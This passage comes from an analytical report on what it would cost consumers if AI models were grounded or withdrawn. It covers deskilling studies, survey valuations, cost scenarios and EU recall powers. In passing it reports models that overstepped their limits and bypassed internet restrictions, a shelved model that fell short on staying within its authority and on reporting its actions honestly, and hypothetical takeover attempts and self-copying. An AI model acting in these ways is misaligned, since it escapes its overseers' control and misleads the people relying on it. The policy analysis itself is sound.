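Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the final phase came about 17 months after the first on average. That extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill.

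The two studies do not settle whether AI made experienced doctors worse at working alone. The Polish result is a reason for concern, but it would be unwise to assume a similar decline in other professions.

### Learning with AI and then losing it

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill to do it alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students practising mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students who used a version similar to ordinary ChatGPT got 48% better grades during practice than students without AI. After they lost access, their grades were 17% worse than those of students who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

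The students probably learned less during practice because GPT-4 was doing the work, so their worse grades don't mean that they forgot mathematics they already knew. An employer who loses access to AI may not care whether workers forgot a skill or never learned it, since the work suffers either way, but the difference affects how quickly the workers could recover.

Even a few minutes with AI can affect how people perform without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems until the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone answered the last three problems alone.

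| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left more weak students in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before anyone had AI, and the gap was 6 points, down from 17 in the first.

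Some people had become less willing to try. The AI group skipped more problems in all three experiments, though the difference in the second was not statistically significant. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain only about half of the gap in correct answers, and the rest came from wrong answers. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so those wrong answers may have more to do with missed practice, because the group without AI had just worked through similar problems alone.

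In the second experiment, people who said they mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use GPT-5, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of them then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than those who hadn't, and 5.1 points higher a week later. They had also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information than the other students.

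The experiments may disagree because students had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect what they earned, whereas Liu and colleagues paid people the same however many problems they solved. The way people used AI also seems to matter. When students had AI write for them, their essays improved at first, but the improvement vanished once they had to write alone. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Contractor and Reyes, software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, and those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it.

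### When the staff or the procedures are gone

An organisation can lose its ability to work without AI even if every employee keeps their skills. What it can do by hand depends on both how many people it has and how much each can do:

$$\text{unaided output} = \text{number of staff} \times \text{unaided output per person}$$

The help desk in the outage example received 1,000 questions a day, and its staff could answer 700 of them without AI. If their output fell by 21%, the relative decline in the Polish study, they could answer about 550. If the company had instead halved its staff because AI was doing more of the work, the remaining employees could answer 350, even with their skills intact. With both changes, they could answer about 275.

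The removal experiments tested individuals, so they can't show how often companies have cut staff this deeply. Judging by the arithmetic, though, staff numbers could matter more than skill. A company can't quickly rehire people who have found other jobs, especially if competitors are also trying to hire them.

A company can also lose the knowledge of how to do a task. Suppose an AI agent takes over checking invoices from an employee who knew which records to compare and whom to call about a mistake. If that employee leaves and nobody keeps the instructions up to date, the remaining staff have to work out the procedure again when the AI is withdrawn. The Pentagon staff who went back to searching datasets in Excel after the ban on Claude hadn't lost this knowledge, but they had needed AI for only part of the job.

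Some work has no manual version to go back to. Developers told METR that they attempt different kinds of tasks when they have AI agents, so without agents they might not do those tasks at all. Losing such work may only return a company to where it was before, but the damage is greater if something else depends on it. A software company could manage without an agent that writes extra tests, but it might struggle to repair a product that agents wrote and no employee has read closely. This risk is inferred from how the work is organised, though the Korean developer who copied code he didn't fully understand is a small example of how it could arise.

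### Would skills return with practice?

A long withdrawal would give people plenty of practice, so they might regain any skills they had lost. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this could explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

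However, the Polish doctors were already getting regular practice. They did nearly half of the examinations in the later period without AI, and their detection rate still seems to have fallen. This may be because AI had changed how they looked at the screen. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved around less when they used a similar tool. If that habit carried over to days without AI, a complete break might help more than occasional practice. This is speculative, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a few AI-free days a month will keep its doctors prepared.

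If skills do return within weeks, their temporary loss would add fairly little to the harm from a long withdrawal. Suppose the insurance clerk starts at 8 letters a day and improves steadily to her old rate of 10 over 30 working days. She would write about 30 fewer letters in that time than if her skill had never declined. Even with her skill intact, losing the AI would have reduced her output by 180 letters.

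Averages like this are less reassuring in work where a single mistake can cause serious harm. A doctor may regain their skill within a month, but that doesn't help a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed in the first week.

Recovery time is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing AI, so they can't tell whether the effect would last a day or a month. The two studies of Italy's ban have conflicting results on whether novice developers did worse at all.

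Practice can restore a skill only to people who once had it. The student who had never programmed without ChatGPT would have to learn from the beginning, and she told the researchers she had little desire to. A company with many employees like her would need experienced staff to teach them, when those staff would already be doing most of the work AI used to do.

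## What would grounding a whole model family cost?

Grounding every model from one large AI developer for 30 days might cost American consumers about $4 billion. Losing a single model while its predecessor stayed available might cost them $0.5 billion, and losing all leading models about $14 billion. These estimates start from a survey of how much people would want to be paid to go without AI, and they depend heavily on guesses about what people would use instead. They also leave out businesses, which could easily lose more than consumers.

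### How much would people want for giving up AI?

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,908 American users of generative AI in March 2026. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Nobody received the money or had to give anything up.

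The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers. In simplified form, the share of users who would rather keep AI than take an offer of *p* dollars is

$$\text{share who keep AI} = \frac{1}{1 + (p/m)^{\beta}}$$

where *m* is the median, the offer that half of users would accept, and *β* measures how quickly people give in as the offer rises. The median was about $11. The mean is the area under the curve up to $500, which was $124.50.

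The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of users want far more than the rest. The $500 offer was too low for 12% of users. If each of them is counted at $500, they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they want $1,000 on average, the mean rises to about $185.

Multiplying the mean by 115 million users gives $14.4 billion a month, or $172 billion a year. The total has grown quickly. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates $183 billion a year by July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

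People's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money. The respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and they may use AI more than most people do. The questionnaire also said "any AI tool", which some respondents might have read as giving up only one tool.

Respondents presumably also imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it. A student might want a lot of money to do that, because classmates with AI would get ahead. If the whole class lost AI, the student wouldn't have that disadvantage, so adding up individual answers could overstate the cost of a grounding.

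### Three groundings of 30 days

For a whole population, the cost formula becomes

$$C = A \times \big(k + t \times v \times (1-q)\big)$$

*A* is the number of users affected, *k* is the average switching cost, *t* is the length of the grounding in months and *v* is the $124.50 that an average user would want in exchange for going a month without AI. The fallback keeps a fraction *q* of that value. Setting *q* to zero still assumes that people have search engines and their own skills, because respondents could take those into account when they answered.

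*v* comes from the survey, but the other numbers are assumptions. Suppose the developer accounts for half of AI use and all of its customers use the model. Half seems reasonable for a leading developer because, although 81% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month, the average person used 2.6 AI products.

In the first case, the developer grounds one model and its users go back to its predecessor, which gives them 95% of the value. Each user spends five minutes adjusting, which costs $2.50 if their time is worth $30 an hour.

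In the second case, the developer grounds all its models. Half of its users spend 30 minutes switching to a rival and keep 90% of the value. The other half have no AI. Rivals could take this many people only if a third of their capacity had been idle, by the earlier calculation.

In the third case, all leading developers ground their models, and the remaining smaller models can serve too few people to matter. This case has no separate switching cost because respondents' answers should already include the trouble of doing without AI.

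| | One model | One developer's models | All leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected | 57.7 million | 57.7 million | 115.3 million |
| Value kept, on average | 95% | 45% | None |
| Switching cost per user, on average | $2.50 | $7.50 | None added |
| Lost value | $0.36 billion | $3.95 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Total switching cost | $0.14 billion | $0.43 billion | None added |
| Total cost | $0.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $14.4 billion |

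Some evidence suggests that people place little value on small differences between models. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four unnamed models and then bid for access. Anyone whose bid met a randomly drawn price bought access at that price, so people had no reason to bid less than they thought access was worth. Participants consistently preferred some styles, but their ratings of aesthetic quality did not predict their bids. A study this small could have missed a modest effect. Hua's small and uncertain estimate for Fable 5 also fits a fallback of about 95%, though it measures programmers' output, not what they would pay.

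Evidence on rivals is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI tools, and they suggest this may be because the tools are close substitutes. But they asked people about losing all AI tools, so the answers don't show how much people would mind losing just one.

### How the answer changes with fallback and length

The next table varies one assumption at a time. With a better fallback, the predecessor keeps 99% of the value, rivals have room for every displaced user, or the smaller models keep half the value of the leading ones. With a worse fallback, the predecessor keeps only 80%, or rivals have no room. The third case has no worse version because it already assumes the worst fallback.

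| Case | 19 days | 30 days | 90 days | 30 days, better fallback | 30 days, worse fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| One developer's models | $2.9 billion | $4.4 billion | $12.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| All leading models | $9.1 billion | $14.4 billion | $43.1 billion | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion |

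The quality of the fallback can matter as much as the number of models withdrawn. Losing one model costs $1.6 billion if its predecessor is a poor substitute, the same as losing all of a developer's models when rivals have plenty of spare capacity.

The 90-day figures allow for no improvement after the first month. If rivals rented the grounded developer's idle chips, they might serve three quarters of the displaced users in the second month and all of them in the third. The cost of losing one developer for 90 days would then fall from $12.3 billion to $7.9 billion. If all leading models disappeared, no rival could expand, and the monthly loss might grow. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that people might want more than 12 times the monthly sum to go without AI for a year.

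The rivals' existing customers could also get worse service. When demand for GPT-6 Astra surged in September 2026, many OpenAI users complained that its models had become less intelligent, according to *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. If the cause was a shortage of computing power, a rush of users from a grounded rival could have the same effect. The estimate does not include that harm.

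### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is probably lost business output. About half of the survey's respondents used AI for work, so their answers may include some of the time and effort it saves them, but not what their employers would lose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI supports between 1% and 7% of working hours. If the true figure is 5%, and losing AI would cut output during those hours by a fifth, total output would fall by 1%. In an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion a year, that is $25 billion a month, well above the $14.4 billion that consumers would lose if all leading models were withdrawn.

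That calculation is only an illustration. Companies would make up some of the work later, which would lower the cost, but the calculation also leaves out automated processes that use no working hours.

Disruption to critical services could matter even more. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) warns that in some industries, shutting down a model could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. The three-month electricity shortage described earlier would cost about 50 times what consumers would lose if all leading models were gone for 90 days. No past withdrawal shows that a power grid or hospital would fail without a language model, but if even one large service did, the consumer estimate would be far too low.

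The estimate also excludes people outside the United States and users aged 65 or over. It leaves out developers' lost income, since a person who gives up AI also stops paying for it. Consumer revenue for four large AI companies was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, or $1.2 billion a month.

Counting some of the omitted effects would lower the estimated cost. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not count possible harms from AI, such as addiction and lost expertise. A person who depends on a chatbot in an unhealthy way might want a lot of money to give it up and still be better off without it.

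### Do past withdrawals make grounding look too costly?

Protests can make a withdrawal look more harmful than it is, as the campaign for GPT-4o may have done. But a small group can still bear much of the harm. In the survey, the 12% who refused $500 account for about half of the total value. Nobody knows whether the people who protest are also the ones who value AI most.

Outage figures can also exaggerate the loss, because people do some of the missed work later. Researchers have not measured how much they make up, and catching up would be harder after a month-long grounding.

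Losses might also shrink as people adjust, in which case the first few days would overstate later losses. The evidence from Italy is mixed, since the gap in developers' output narrowed for three weeks and then widened again.

### Or do they make it look too cheap?

There is much stronger evidence that past losses were small because users had alternatives. Most of the Fable 5 users Hua studied moved to Opus 4.8, and Italians could still use GitHub Copilot or bypass the block. In the worked estimate, the average affected user loses about $9 when a good predecessor remains available and $125 when no AI does. No past withdrawal comes close to testing the $125 figure.

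People also value AI more than they used to. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 502 people in December 2024, the median user wanted only $0.52 to give up AI for a month. Italy's ban came more than a year and a half before that survey, so the ban is probably a poor guide to what users would lose now. Average value fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the growth may not continue.

In most of the episodes, users expected the service to return. This expectation may have reduced their losses, because they could postpone work, or increased them, because they were less likely to pay for a replacement.

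AI agents now run some processes from start to finish, which could make a grounding much more disruptive than earlier withdrawals, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic's outage on November 13 prevented some scheduled tasks from running at all, but the company has not published their value. The cost would depend partly on whether a business still had enough people who knew how to do the work by hand. Consumers may not think of such processes when they answer a survey, especially if the agent works for a company they deal with.

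Past withdrawals are probably a fair guide to the cost of losing one model when a good predecessor remains. They probably understate the cost of a wider grounding, because the best-supported differences, fewer fallbacks and heavier use, would both raise it.

### Did OpenAI's September pause cost customers anything?

In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after its models overstepped their limits in training and testing. Neither decision seems to have taken a released model away from customers.

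The pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a model, so the pause could have included customers' agents. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when the pause ended on October 1, after 11 days, OpenAI said it had resumed training and "internal inference". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes the company's research settings from the settings where customers use released models.

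ChatGPT and Codex failed on September 25, during the pause. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI down* does not link the outage to the pause, and it quotes a user who complained that the problem wasn't limited to Astra. This complaint suggests OpenAI was still offering its best released model, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one user.

Customers may have been harmed in a less visible way, by getting new models later. The technology site tbreak made this point about OpenAI's August pause, which stopped training but not service to customers. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved in the September incident. It has not estimated how much either delay will harm customers.

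### Why shelving a model is cheaper than withdrawing it

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Jain also said OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

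Customers had never used the model in their work, so they had nothing to replace and lost only the improvement it might have brought. Suppose it would have made OpenAI's service 5% more valuable to the 57.7 million users in the worked example. Each month of delay would then cost them $0.36 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for the first month after withdrawing a released model. The gap is small because people using a chat app can change models in minutes. It would be much larger for companies that had built software around a released model.

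Withdrawing a model would probably also cause more anger than shelving an unreleased one of equal value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people tend to want more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it.

Shelving a model still costs the developer something. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the base model and train it further, so it may recover some of its investment. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day the news broke.

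Withdrawing a model tends to become more disruptive after release, as more customers come to rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues point to two early cases where a model was withdrawn before much of this reliance had developed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. The growing disruption is a reason to test models thoroughly before release, but developers still need to be able to withdraw them later. O'Brien and colleagues expect some dangers to appear only after release, for example when users find new ways to extend what a model can do.

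### Could a developer withdraw less?

O'Brien and colleagues describe four options a developer has short of a full shutdown: blocking certain users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing some of its features, and banning risky uses. After a takeover attempt, a developer could stop sibling models from running code or controlling other software but leave ordinary chat available. Many consumers would keep most of what they value, since 83% of survey respondents use AI to find information and 54% for writing. Businesses that rely on agents would lose much more.

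Whether this would be safe depends on the fault. If a model's main danger is that it can break into computers, taking away its tools may help a lot. If it is good at manipulating people, it could do harm through chat alone.

A developer could also exempt essential users. In one scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits use for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. In another, it cuts off even approved customers, because attackers could hijack their accounts. Exemptions make more sense when the danger comes from certain users than when it comes from the model itself, because a model that might attempt a takeover could be just as dangerous inside a hospital. For essential users, O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback in advance, such as a weaker system or human staff.

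O'Brien and colleagues say that a developer might also have to withdraw earlier versions of a model if it can't tell whether going back to one would solve the problem. In the worked estimate, the cost rises from $0.5 billion to $4.4 billion if consumers lose the predecessor and the rest of the developer's models too. Knowing quickly which sibling models share the fault could therefore save consumers billions of dollars.

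### How likely must the danger be?

Grounding is worth its cost if

$$\text{reduction in the chance of disaster} \times \text{harm from the disaster} > \text{cost of grounding}$$

O'Brien and colleagues use a definition of catastrophic risk that includes events causing several million deaths. If a disaster would kill three million people and preventing each death is worth $10 million, the harm would be $30 trillion. A smaller disaster, such as a damaging cyberattack, might cost $50 billion. The table shows how much a 30-day grounding would have to reduce the chance of each disaster to justify its cost to American consumers.

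| Grounding | Cost | $50 billion disaster | $30 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | $0.5 billion | 1 percentage point | 1 in 60,000 |
| One developer's models | $4.4 billion | 9 percentage points | 1 in 6,800 |
| All leading models | $14.4 billion | 29 percentage points | 1 in 2,100 |

Even a small reduction in the risk of the larger disaster would justify grounding every leading model. But the costs in the table cover only American consumers, whereas the deaths could happen anywhere. If including businesses and other countries raised the cost tenfold, the reduction needed for the third case would be about 1 in 200. Grounding every leading model would then cost more than a $50 billion disaster.

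The benefit of grounding depends on how much it reduces the risk, which can be very little even when the danger is real. The suspension of Fable 5 may be an example, if other models could find the same vulnerabilities. Grounding would also achieve little if the suspect model had already copied itself to computers outside the developer's control. It could even add to the danger if security teams lost the AI they needed to stop an attack.

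If warnings that met the 1-in-6,800 threshold arrived every month, acting on each one would keep a developer's models out of service all year. Officials would need to know roughly how often such warnings are false, but there have been too few serious incidents to estimate that.

A grounding could also be shorter than 30 days. If all the developer's users simply waited, the first three days would cost consumers about $0.7 billion. Investigators could use that time to look for the fault in each sibling model and return the safe ones to service. The case for a short grounding is strongest when investigators expect to learn something quickly, and weaker if they have no good test for the fault.

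### Who would decide?

A developer may judge the costs differently from the public, because it would lose revenue and perhaps some customers for good, while most of the benefit of preventing a disaster would go to other people. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies that withdraw models for safety will fall behind those that don't, and suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to reduce this problem. They also recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model, so that customers know it could happen.

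In the European Union, regulators can act if a developer does not. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this the most extreme measure that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can require. Article 93 doesn't set out how to weigh the harm to users, though "appropriate" presumably leaves room to consider it.

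The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. This could avoid an expensive withdrawal when a narrower fix would work. The dialogue is optional, so the AI Office could skip it in an emergency, when the models might otherwise keep running during the talks.

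A European recall would also be narrower than a grounding. It would take the model away from customers in the EU, but the developer could keep running it elsewhere. A model trying to seize control of computers could reach European systems from a data centre in another country, so Europeans might lose access to the model and still face much of the danger.
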